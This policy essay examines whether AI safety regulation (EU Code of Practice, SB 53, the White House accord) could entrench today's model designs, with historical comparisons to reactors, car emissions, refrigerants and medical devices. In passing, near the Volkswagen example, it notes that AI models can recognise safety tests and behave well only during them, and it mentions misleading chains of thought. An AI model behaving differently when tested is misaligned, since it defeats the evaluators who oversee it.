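Even a company that can afford new safety tools may have to keep the old ones if a rule requires them. A rule can set how safe a model must be, or it can prescribe a method, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Most AI rules now in force fall between the two. They require developers to assess a model's risks, take appropriate steps against them and report what they did, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides what is appropriate.

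### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them, and the European Commission expects the chapter to be relevant to only a small number of companies. The duties are law, but signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

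The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists eight kinds of safety measure:

- filtering the training data, for example to remove text that might lead a model to write misleading chains of thought
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs or outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for example by tuning it to refuse certain requests
- releasing the model in stages, perhaps to vetted users first
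- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that provide strong quantitative guarantees about behaviour
- techniques that make groups of AI agents safer, such as ways to identify each agent
- other emerging methods, such as ways to make the chain of thought transparent

The Code lists refusal training, filters and readable reasoning only as examples. Signatories commit to measures that are appropriate and that hold up against people who try to defeat them. "Appropriate" explicitly includes methods more innovative than the state of the art. A company must be able to justify its choice of method, conventional or not, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Under the Code, if a company can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance. A developer of Scientist AI could therefore comply without refusal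 training or a chain of thought. The Code's item on quantitative guarantees would suit researchers who want to prove their systems safe.

The Code does favour incumbents when it defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. Those providers currently sell language models, so their shared practices become the reference point for everyone else.

### Where the Code assumes a finished model

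The Code suits systems that keep learning less well. A signatory completes a full risk assessment before releasing a model. If the signatory later makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, it has to complete another full assessment before customers get the changed version. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A system that updated its weights every working day would go through at least 20 more versions in that time.

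A developer could try to show in advance that the system will stay safe through all its likely changes, so that ordinary updates would not need a new assessment. But methods for predicting those changes are still experimental. The Code also names the ability to learn new tasks adaptively as a possible source of systemic risk. These provisions do not ban continual learning, but they suit models with fixed weights, and they matter more for entrenchment than the list of examples does.

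Companies also get lighter duties for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. For instance, they don't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of their report. To qualify, the model must be essentially no more capable than the earlier one and raise no materially different risk scenario. A text diffusion model could meet these conditions, though its developer would have to explain more than if it had trained another transformer. This gives transformers only a small advantage, because a model that is more capable than any before it doesn't qualify, whatever its design.

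### What developers must report about a design

When signatories release a model, they give the AI Office a report that describes its architecture, how they trained it and how it differs from their other models. The report must also cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider picture of risk. The Code's examples include a new architecture that is much more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, but the company must still send an interim report without delay, and that report must include any such changes. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for ten years in case the AI Office asks for it.

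TNW points out that the Code turns the reporting Korbak and his co-authors asked for in 2025 into a filing with a regulator. A signatory that released a looped model would have to describe the model's architecture to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

This is extra paperwork for a new design, but the Code sets no minimum level of readability. It may still create one indirectly, because signatories have to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If a company named the loss of readable reasoning as one of those conditions, it would be setting itself the kind of limit that was missing when OpenAI released Astra.

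### Training compute as a sign of risk

Lawmakers have to decide which models are dangerous enough for these duties to apply. They have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations in training, on the assumption that the largest training runs produce the riskiest models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later tuning and reinforcement learning.

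For pretraining a transformer, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6\,r\,N\,D,$$

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and r the number of times the model runs its layers for each token. An ordinary transformer (r = 1) with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's line and below California's. If it looped twice through all its layers, it would need twice as many. Counting operations therefore treats extra loops much like extra layers, whereas a threshold based on the number of weights would miss them.

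SB 53 is in force and, according to National Law Review, requires any company that has trained a model above the law's compute threshold to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

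The assumption behind the thresholds now looks doubtful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, may still have used more. One model above the threshold would make Anthropic subject to SB 53, but the company would not have to publish transparency reports for models below it.

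In Europe, the complaint is instead that the threshold could cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected its duties to fall on 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The European threshold may therefore soon cover many models that are far from the frontier. The other threshold already misses some models that reached the frontier, and both problems arise because developers keep getting more ability out of each operation.

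Lawmakers still have practical reasons to use compute as a measure. California reviews its definitions every year, and its statute (reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*) favours ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply before training, when nobody can yet measure what the model is able to do. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

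### What a compute threshold does to a successor

A threshold on training compute gives developers a reason to prefer designs that need less of it. Suppose a company needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model of the current kind. A successor that reached the same ability with a tenth of the compute would fall below California's threshold, and one that needed a hundredth would also fall below the EU's.

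Looping alone would rarely change a model's legal position. Even an 18% saving, the largest in the September study of looped models, would bring a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if it would otherwise have used less than about 1.22 × 10²⁶.

The incentive is also weak as long as compliance is cheap. Let q be what a developer saves because the successor escapes the rules. It then switches when

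$$g + q > h + s,$$

where g is again the performance gain, h the general switching cost and s the cost of new safety tools. In the earlier example of a distant design on the same chips, h + s was $22.5 billion and the gain grew by $5 billion a year. If q is $100 million, the company switches about a week sooner. It would take a saving of $2.5 billion to bring the switch forward by six months and cancel the delay due to safety tools. Rules that mostly require disclosure probably cost far less than that.

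Developers also tend to use savings in compute for more training. A company with a design ten times as efficient would probably soon train it with as much compute as before, putting it back above the compute threshold.

The exemption matters much more if Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics chip could train a brain-like AI. A chip that did 100 trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁵. The EU's definition of systemic risk ultimately rests on capability, so it could in principle still cover such a system, but regulators would have to find it first. SB 53 covers only models trained on a broad data set, and it is unclear whether that includes a system that learned mainly from its own experience in a simulated world.

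Pachocki has proposed a different measure. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data but sees several drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A successor that learned mostly from rewards might have no comparable loss, and a diffusion model's loss is normally only an estimate of a bound. Unless the companies' other measurements covered these designs, such a limit would restrict the current paradigm but not its rivals.

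### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

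The published commitments don't specify any technique, and each company sets its own standards. But a company has only a month between announcing its timetable and having its standards in place, which is too little time to develop much that is new, so the first standards will very probably describe what the companies already do, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring.

### How an audit can settle on one method

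If the rules require only adequate safety, an auditor still needs something to check against, and the easiest things to use are the company's own standards, the examples in the EU Code and other companies' practices. If something goes wrong after an auditor approves an unusual method, they can't point to everyone else who uses it, as they could with a common one, and have only their own judgement to cite. They will therefore want more evidence for an unusual method and may still refuse it.

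An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose two models are equally safe, but the one with familiar safety methods has a 95% chance of passing its first audit and the one with unfamiliar methods has a 70% chance. If failing delays release by three months, the expected delay is 0.15 months for the first and 0.9 months for the second. At $1 billion per month of delay, the unfamiliar methods cost an extra $750 million, more than seven times the earlier estimate for rebuilding the safety tools of a similar design. Developers would have good reason to choose the familiar methods, auditors would get more practice with them, and the difference in pass rates would probably grow. This is Arthur's model with safety methods as the competing technologies, and it works even if the wording of the rule never changes.

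The EU's examples could spread well beyond Europe in this way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

These rules need not favour the current paradigm. An auditor who checks only whether attacks on a model succeed has no reason to care how the defence works. A signatory of the EU Code can cite its provision on alternative methods. Because the White House pledges are voluntary, a company could release a model that its auditor disliked. The claim that checklists will harden is a prediction about audits that have barely begun, so there is no record yet of an auditor rejecting a safe but unusual design.

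### California's next rules

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. As described there, the laws cover who assesses the models but don't specify which safety methods an auditor should accept.

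The same announcement makes recommendations that go much further but are not law. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and use. If those standards prescribed particular controls, they could write today's methods into law and leave companies less room to argue for an alternative than they have under the EU Code. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns more generally that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", but also that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies disclose evidence before lawmakers decide what to require.

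Another recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. It doesn't mention any safety method, but it could delay a change of paradigm more directly than any of the rules above, because AI systems may do much of the research needed to find a better design. A cap would also slow improvements to current models, so it is hard to predict whether it would hold back the current paradigm or its possible replacements more.

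### Which rules could entrench a technique

None of the rules in the table that are now in force requires refusal training, an output filter or a readable chain of thought. The last row is the legal cap from the earlier discussion of readable reasoning.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it fixes | Likely effect on a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties and Code of Practice | Duties in force; Code voluntary | Acceptable risk, with reports on design | Neutral on most architectures, awkward for continual learning |
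| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | In force as a presumption | Size of the training run | Slightly favours designs that need less computing |
| SB 53 | In force; definitions under review | Disclosure, mainly for models above 10²⁶ operations | Neutral on technique, slightly favours designs that need less computing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December | Teams, auditors and companies' own standards | Neutral as written, but audits could favour familiar methods |
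| California's November recommendations | Not law | State standards and a possible cap on AI that designs AI | Could entrench methods if the standards name them; the cap could cause delay |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Proposal | How well a model predicts text | Holds back the current paradigm |
| Cap on opaque serial depth | Proposal | The design itself | Shuts out feedback designs |

The proposed loss limits work against the current paradigm, and the thresholds do so weakly. A cap on opaque serial depth would openly entrench part of it. The EU's procedure for changed models and auditors' habits pose a less visible risk, because either could favour present methods without anyone having decided that they are the best.

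## Past cases in which safety standards shaped technology

AI auditing has barely begun, but governments have regulated reactors, cars, refrigerators and medical devices for decades. In each industry, critics have blamed a safety rule for holding back a better technology. Assessing each case means asking whether the rule made the winning technology dominant or only confirmed a lead it already had, whether the technology it kept out was better, how long the delay lasted, and what ended it.

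### Nuclear reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan presents the dominance of light water as a case of Arthur's theory. He treats light water as inferior to other technologies and attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines.

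The Navy needed a compact reactor and cared little about the price of electricity. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed in 1955 with a light-water reactor. Its next, the *Seawolf*, had a sodium-cooled reactor that leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one. The naval reactor team and the manufacturer Westinghouse then built the first full-scale civilian plant in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants to utilities at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a company can rescue a better technology by subsidising its first customers, but General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised the technology that was already ahead.

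US licensing rules written for light-water reactors confirmed a lead that the Navy, the manufacturers and the US government had already created. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, now Appendix A to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, dates from 1971. A 1967 draft would have given guidance for reactors of every type. The final version set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the commission had already permitted, and offered only guidance for the rest. France had given up its gas-cooled design in 1969, so the 1971 criteria can't have caused that decision.

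The criteria could still hinder a rival design. One of them requires an essentially leaktight barrier against the release of radioactivity. The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, relies on a coating that in effect gives each particle of fuel its own containment, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, concluded that slightly more than half of the 55 criteria could apply to reactors that don't use light water. That left about 25 that needed changing or replacing.

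In 2013 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy began working out how to adapt the NRC's general design criteria, which were written for light-water reactors, to other designs. Almost five years later, in 2018, the NRC published *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors*. It contains adapted criteria for sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors, but they aren't binding, and each applicant still has to justify its own criteria.

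It is less clear that the rivals were better. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter, so they are more efficient and can supply steam to factories. X-energy also expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres around its plant, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional reactors. But the last American attempt, a 330-megawatt reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, came online in 1979 and lasted only ten years because of repeated malfunctions and expensive repairs (Canary Media, 2026). Someone who believes in lock-in could reply that light-water reactors also had early failures, which experience fixed. In Arthur's model, an outside observer can't distinguish an inherently bad technology from one that people have had too little practice with.

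The criteria explain far less than the full gap of about 50 years between 1971 and the first new permits. According to the NRC's guidance, the plants operating in 2018 had received their construction permits between 1964 and 1978. After that, American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors, so a design with no record would have struggled to find customers anyway. Britain provides a rough comparison. Its regulator asks operators to make a safety case and doesn't prescribe a design, and Britain built gas-cooled reactors for about thirty years before choosing light water for its next plant, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995.

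The cost of the mismatch also looks modest beside the cost of a plant. Utility Dive reported that Part 53, the NRC's proposed rules for any type of reactor, was expected to save the industry and the agency $53.6 million to $68.2 million per applicant. That is less than 2% of the cost of a $4 billion plant. It could matter much more to a small company that has to raise the money before it has sold anything.

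### What recent reactor permits reveal

The NRC (2026) issued Part 53 on 25 March 2026, acknowledging that Part 50's requirements "were built around light-water reactor technology" and that new designs had needed exemptions from them. The new rules are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

By then the NRC had begun to approve other designs. The table shows the time from the start of the NRC's formal review to the construction permit.

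| Plant | Coolant | Review began | Permit | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee | Molten salt | November 2021 | December 2023 | 25 |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 in Wyoming | Liquid sodium | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 |
| Long Mott in Texas, with four Xe-100s | Gas | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 |

TerraPower's construction permit was the first the NRC had issued for a commercial power reactor that doesn't use light water (Office of Nuclear Energy, *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*, 2026).

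Part 53 can't be the reason for these permits. The NRC (2026) authorised TerraPower's three weeks before it issued the new rules, and Long Mott applied more than a year before they took effect. The old rules therefore already allowed such reactors, though not easily. The change was partly in how the NRC applied them. It reviewed Long Mott using a framework meant for any technology, on a schedule about half as long as the agency's historical average, according to Canary Media. Politicians were pressing it to move faster, and the Department of Energy was supporting both commercial projects.

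The falling review times are a mild reason for optimism about AI. In the earlier example of two AI audits, unfamiliar safety methods fell further behind as auditors practised on familiar ones. The NRC instead got faster while reviewing three quite different designs, so a regulator can apparently get better at handling unfamiliar designs in general. The review times are only loosely comparable, because Hermes is a test reactor and the other two are power stations. Rules also weren't the only obstacle before then. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023), from the US government's audit office, found that the NRC had difficulty hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license advanced reactors.

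Long Mott has a permit, but Dow, the chemicals company behind it, hasn't decided whether to build the plant. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant would then need a separate licence to operate. If Dow drops the project, it will probably be because of cost, which would weaken the critics' case that Appendix A was a major obstacle.

### Catalytic converters and lean-burn engines

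Petrol engines give off carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides. A three-way catalytic converter removes all of these by making them react with one another. In one such reaction, nitric oxide and carbon monoxide become nitrogen and carbon dioxide:

$$2\,\mathrm{NO}+2\,\mathrm{CO}\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{N_2}+2\,\mathrm{CO_2}$$

If the exhaust contains spare oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with it instead of with the nitric oxide, most of which escapes. The engine therefore has to burn very close to 14.7 kilograms of air with each kilogram of petrol. Even a few per cent more air largely stops the converter from removing nitrogen oxides. A lean-burn engine uses much more air, often 20 kilograms or more, which can save perhaps a tenth of the fuel, but an ordinary three-way converter can't remove most of the nitrogen oxides from its exhaust.

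An emissions standard created the dominant technology for cleaning car exhaust, the catalytic converter. Drivers gain almost nothing from putting a converter on their own car, so there was hardly any market for one until the US Clean Air Act of 1970. The Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car on sale could meet these limits. A rule is called technology-forcing when it requires, by a set date, a result that no available product achieves.

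Car makers warned that they couldn't meet the deadlines and won several postponements. Congress relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1 gram. But most new American cars had a simple catalytic converter by 1975, and three-way converters became standard in 1981. The government had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalyst. Makers had to add an oxygen sensor and electronic fuel control, which helped to make the carburettor obsolete. A safety rule therefore made an entire industry replace its existing technology in about ten years, whereas people fear that AI rules will entrench existing technology.

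Several conditions helped. The law limited exhaust emissions, which anyone with the right equipment could measure, and carmakers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car they sold. Companies outside the car industry, such as the glassmaker Corning, stood to make a lot of money from converter parts, so the technology didn't depend on carmakers' enthusiasm for it.

The Act never mentioned converters, and Honda met the 1975 limits without one, using a lean-burning engine called the CVCC. Only the later limits on nitrogen oxides made lean burn difficult. In Europe, Ford and the British government backed lean-burn engines during the 1980s, until the European Community agreed in 1989 on limits for small cars that in practice required a three-way converter.

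The Honda Civic VX, introduced in 1992, gives unusually direct evidence of the effect. It had a lean-burn engine in most of the United States, but California had a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, so Honda sold a version there that did not run lean and used more fuel. The two versions were otherwise much the same, so the difference in fuel economy is a fair measure of how much extra fuel the rule made drivers use.

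Neutral wording is not enough to protect a successor technology. An emissions limit in grams per mile doesn't specify a technology, but it still ruled out one kind of engine. An AI rule that required some level of monitorability, without saying how to reach it, could likewise leave written reasoning as the only practical option.

Lean-burn engines saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so the rule excluded them for the harm it was meant to prevent. This obstacle began to weaken in the mid-1990s, a little over ten years after the 1981 limits, when Toyota sold lean-burn cars in Japan with a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides and breaks them down during short bursts of richer fuel. Sulphur in American petrol damaged these catalysts, which further delayed their use in the United States. The new catalysts ended the exclusion without a change in the rule, but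 lean-burn petrol engines remained uncommon.

Standards that measure results are vulnerable to cheating. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and switched on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour deliberately, whereas AI models sometimes recognise a safety test without anyone having trained them to. A technology-forcing rule for AI would need a measure that a model can't satisfy by behaving well only during tests.

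### Propane in refrigerators

Early refrigerators used gases that were poisonous, flammable or both. From the 1930s manufacturers replaced most of these gases with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither. Fluorinated gases became dominant because they were safer in people's kitchens, long before the modern limits on propane were introduced.

Those limits mattered after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer. Most manufacturers moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), many of which don't burn and so met the existing safety standards. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. Flammability standards had helped steer the industry towards the replacement most like CFCs, and it then had to switch again. This case is the closest one here to the worry that AI developers will choose whichever successor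 to today's training paradigm suits their existing monitors.

Propane and a similar gas, isobutane, were available throughout. A kilogram of propane warms the climate about as much as 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with roughly 3,900 for R-404A, an HFC mixture that supermarkets commonly used. The drawback is fire. If m grams of propane leak and spread evenly through V cubic metres of air, the mixture can ignite once

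$$\frac{m}{V}\ge 38\ \text{grams per cubic metre}.$$

For shop refrigerators and freezers, the international standard used to allow up to 150 grams of flammable refrigerant in each cooling circuit. If the refrigerant was propane, a full leak could make about 4 cubic metres of air flammable, the volume of a very small room. The present limit is the amount that could make 13 cubic metres flammable, which is about 500 grams of propane.

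| Equipment | Earlier limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shop refrigerators and freezers, international standard | 150 g of propane (2002) | About 500 g (2019) |
| Self-contained shop refrigerators and freezers, United States | 150 g of propane (2011) | 300 g with doors, 500 g without (2024) |
| Household refrigerators, United States | 57 g of isobutane (2011) | 150 g (2018) |
| Air conditioners and heat pumps, international standard | Depended on the size of the room | Up to 988 g of propane with extra safety measures (2022) |

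Before 2019, a company that wanted to cool a large display cabinet with propane could legally use several circuits of 150 grams each, but it had to pay for the extra compressors and pipes.

The limit for shop equipment lasted 17 years internationally. Rules for household refrigerators differed between countries, so comparing them suggests how much of such a delay comes from rules. In 1993 the East German company Foron, with help from Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that used propane and isobutane, and other European makers soon followed. The EPA didn't approve such gases for new household refrigerators until December 2011. Hundreds of millions of homes now have a refrigerator that runs on isobutane, so for this use the excluded technology was almost certainly good enough and better for the climate. But it isn't fair to blame the rules for all 18 years, because American makers also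 had to convert factories and may have feared lawsuits after a fire.

New evidence and pressure over the climate ended the delay. Engineers studied how gas spreads after a leak, and the 2019 standard allowed the larger amounts only in appliances that pass a test of that spread. That test is a more direct measure of the danger than the old limit in grams. The change depended on those experiments, which companies that made or used HFCs had little reason to pay for.

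### Medical devices and software that must not change

Since 1976, most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States have reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Until 1997, a device with no such predecessor automatically fell into the highest risk class and normally needed the full approval that applies to products like pacemakers. The FDA can now assess new kinds of low-risk and moderate-risk devices through a procedure called De Novo. In the 2025 fiscal year, the standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) and $162,235 for a De Novo request. The evidence usually costs far more than the fee, and a maker has to produce more of it when no similar device is on sale.

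The FDA's 510(k) process clears medical devices that are similar enough to one already on sale, which favors existing technology without specifying any. But similarity doesn't guarantee safety. DePuy's ASR metal hip reached American patients through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many people needed a second operation. Small differences can also add up. If each new device has a part 5% larger than the one before, the part is 63% larger after ten devices.

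In 2019 the FDA observed that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A company could still improve its software, but a change that might significantly affect safety or effectiveness needed a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A company that made such a change every three months would almost always have a version under review.

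In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to get changes to medical devices approved in advance. A company submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test each one and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, more than five and a half years after it proposed the idea.

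There is no good evidence that the FDA held back a better technology for that long. Most medical AI consists of neural networks that developers would have frozen before release anyway, for the same reasons they freeze language models. Nobody has shown on a large scale that a diagnostic system does better if it keeps learning from patients, and it might do worse if one hospital's records contain errors. The rule required what developers were already doing, and its clearest drawback was slower updates.

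The advance plans also don't cover continual learning. A company can promise to retrain its software every year on new scans and release the result only if it passes a fixed test, but it can't describe in advance what the software will learn from whichever patients arrive. Signatories of the EU Code would face the same difficulty if they tried to cover a continually learning system with one assessment.

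### What the cases have in common

In nuclear reactors, refrigerants and medical software, one technology was already dominant before safety rules arrived, and the rules then made it harder to replace. The catalytic converter is the exception, because car makers had no reason to fit one until the law required it. Language models were also well ahead before any of today's AI rules, so those rules can't have created their lead, and the more likely danger is that they will prolong it.

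Safety standards can entrench a technology when their tests are written around it. The reactor criteria define an accident as the loss of coolant through a broken pipe, up to a complete break of the largest one. That is a reasonable concern in a reactor cooled by pressurized water, but it covers little of the risk in a sodium reactor, where the coolant is at low pressure and catches fire on contact with air. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) warned that existing requirements could be inappropriate or inapplicable to other designs, some of which also raise new regulatory issues. Such a test can impose unnecessary requirements on a successor while missing its new hazards.

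Regulators also know the most about technologies already in use. They had operating records for light-water reactors and decades of experience with nonflammable refrigerants. A new design can't have an operating record until regulators let it operate, and a cautious regulator may want to see the record first. Building a small test reactor, such as Hermes, is one way to solve this problem.

Newcomers can often get an exemption, but they have to pay for it. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, calls regulating by exemptions "inherently inefficient", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The first applicant also pays to educate the regulator, which benefits later applicants. Power Magazine reports that the NRC accepted an application for Hermes 2, from the same company as the first Hermes, in June 2023 and finished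 its safety evaluation about 13 months later, even faster than for the first Hermes. If going second is cheaper, every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. The Department of Energy partly solves this by supporting early projects, and a government that wanted alternatives to language models could similarly support the first audit of an unusual design.

The bodies that wrote these standards seldom fixed them unprompted. In 2019 Congress ordered what became Part 53, and in 2022 it authorised the advance plans for medical software. Pressure to replace climate-damaging gases came from outside the flammability committees. The NRC (2026) proposed a much wider overhaul of its licensing rules in July, when Part 50 was 70 years old, and its chairman admitted that the rules had "not kept pace with new technologies".

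### Where AI differs

A reactor like those planned for Long Mott should run for 60 years, and a refrigerator for ten or more. Developers replace AI models within a year or two, often much sooner, and they can change the software around a model in a day. If a rule pushed them towards a poor design this year, they could abandon it in the next generation and scrap little except chips that don't suit the new design. But this speed also makes delays more damaging. An 18-month review is quick for a power station that will run for decades, but it could be longer than an AI model's commercial life.

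Licensing is also rare in AI. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission, so an applicant with an unusual design has to wait until the agency is satisfied. The AI rules described earlier let developers release a general-purpose model without a permit, and it is mostly up to the regulator to object. AI developers therefore have much less to fear from an official who doesn't understand their design. This would change if governments introduced licences, or if insurers and large customers began to refuse models without an auditor's approval.

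AI safety tools are partly portable, especially text filters and behavioural tests. About half of the criteria for reactors also carried over, but there the other half can require new pipes, new fuel tests and years of analysis.

AI is harder to regulate neutrally than nuclear reactors because its risks are harder to measure. Part 53 lets reactor designers justify their choices with risk analyses, which works tolerably well because engineers know a lot about how often pumps fail and how hot fuel gets. There is not yet a comparable way to calculate how often a new kind of AI would deceive its users. Regulators who can't measure the risk are more likely to fall back on a list of approved methods. Better measurements of AI risk would therefore make it easier to approve successors to today's training methods, as well as to keep dangerous models out.

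### The bias in famous cases

Past cases can show how a safety standard holds a technology back, but we can't use them to estimate how likely this is to happen with AI, because people remember the cases in which something interesting happened. Economists looking for lock-in study reactors and keyboards, and few write about safety standards that had no effect on which technology won. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 standards exist and 10 of them delayed a better technology. If researchers write up 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases will show a harmful delay, although only a tenth of all the standards caused one.

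Boeing's 787 is a less famous counterexample, in which the safety standard adapted to the technology. American rules for airliners had developed around aluminium, and Boeing made much of this aircraft from carbon fibre. The Federal Aviation Administration has a procedure for features that its rules don't anticipate, and it wrote special conditions that required the new fuselage to protect passengers in a crash about as well as a metal one. The aircraft entered service in 2011, more than three years late, mainly because of supplier and production problems.

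The record could also be biased in the opposite direction. An engineer who expects a design to fail its licensing review may drop it before applying, and an investor may turn it down for the same reason. Such decisions leave no application, permit date or review time on record. Standards may have blocked more designs than these cases show, especially in the nuclear industry, where even a test reactor needs a permit. An AI researcher can usually build and test a small version of a new design without permission, so if a later rule kept a promising idea off the market, there would more likely be some evidence of it.
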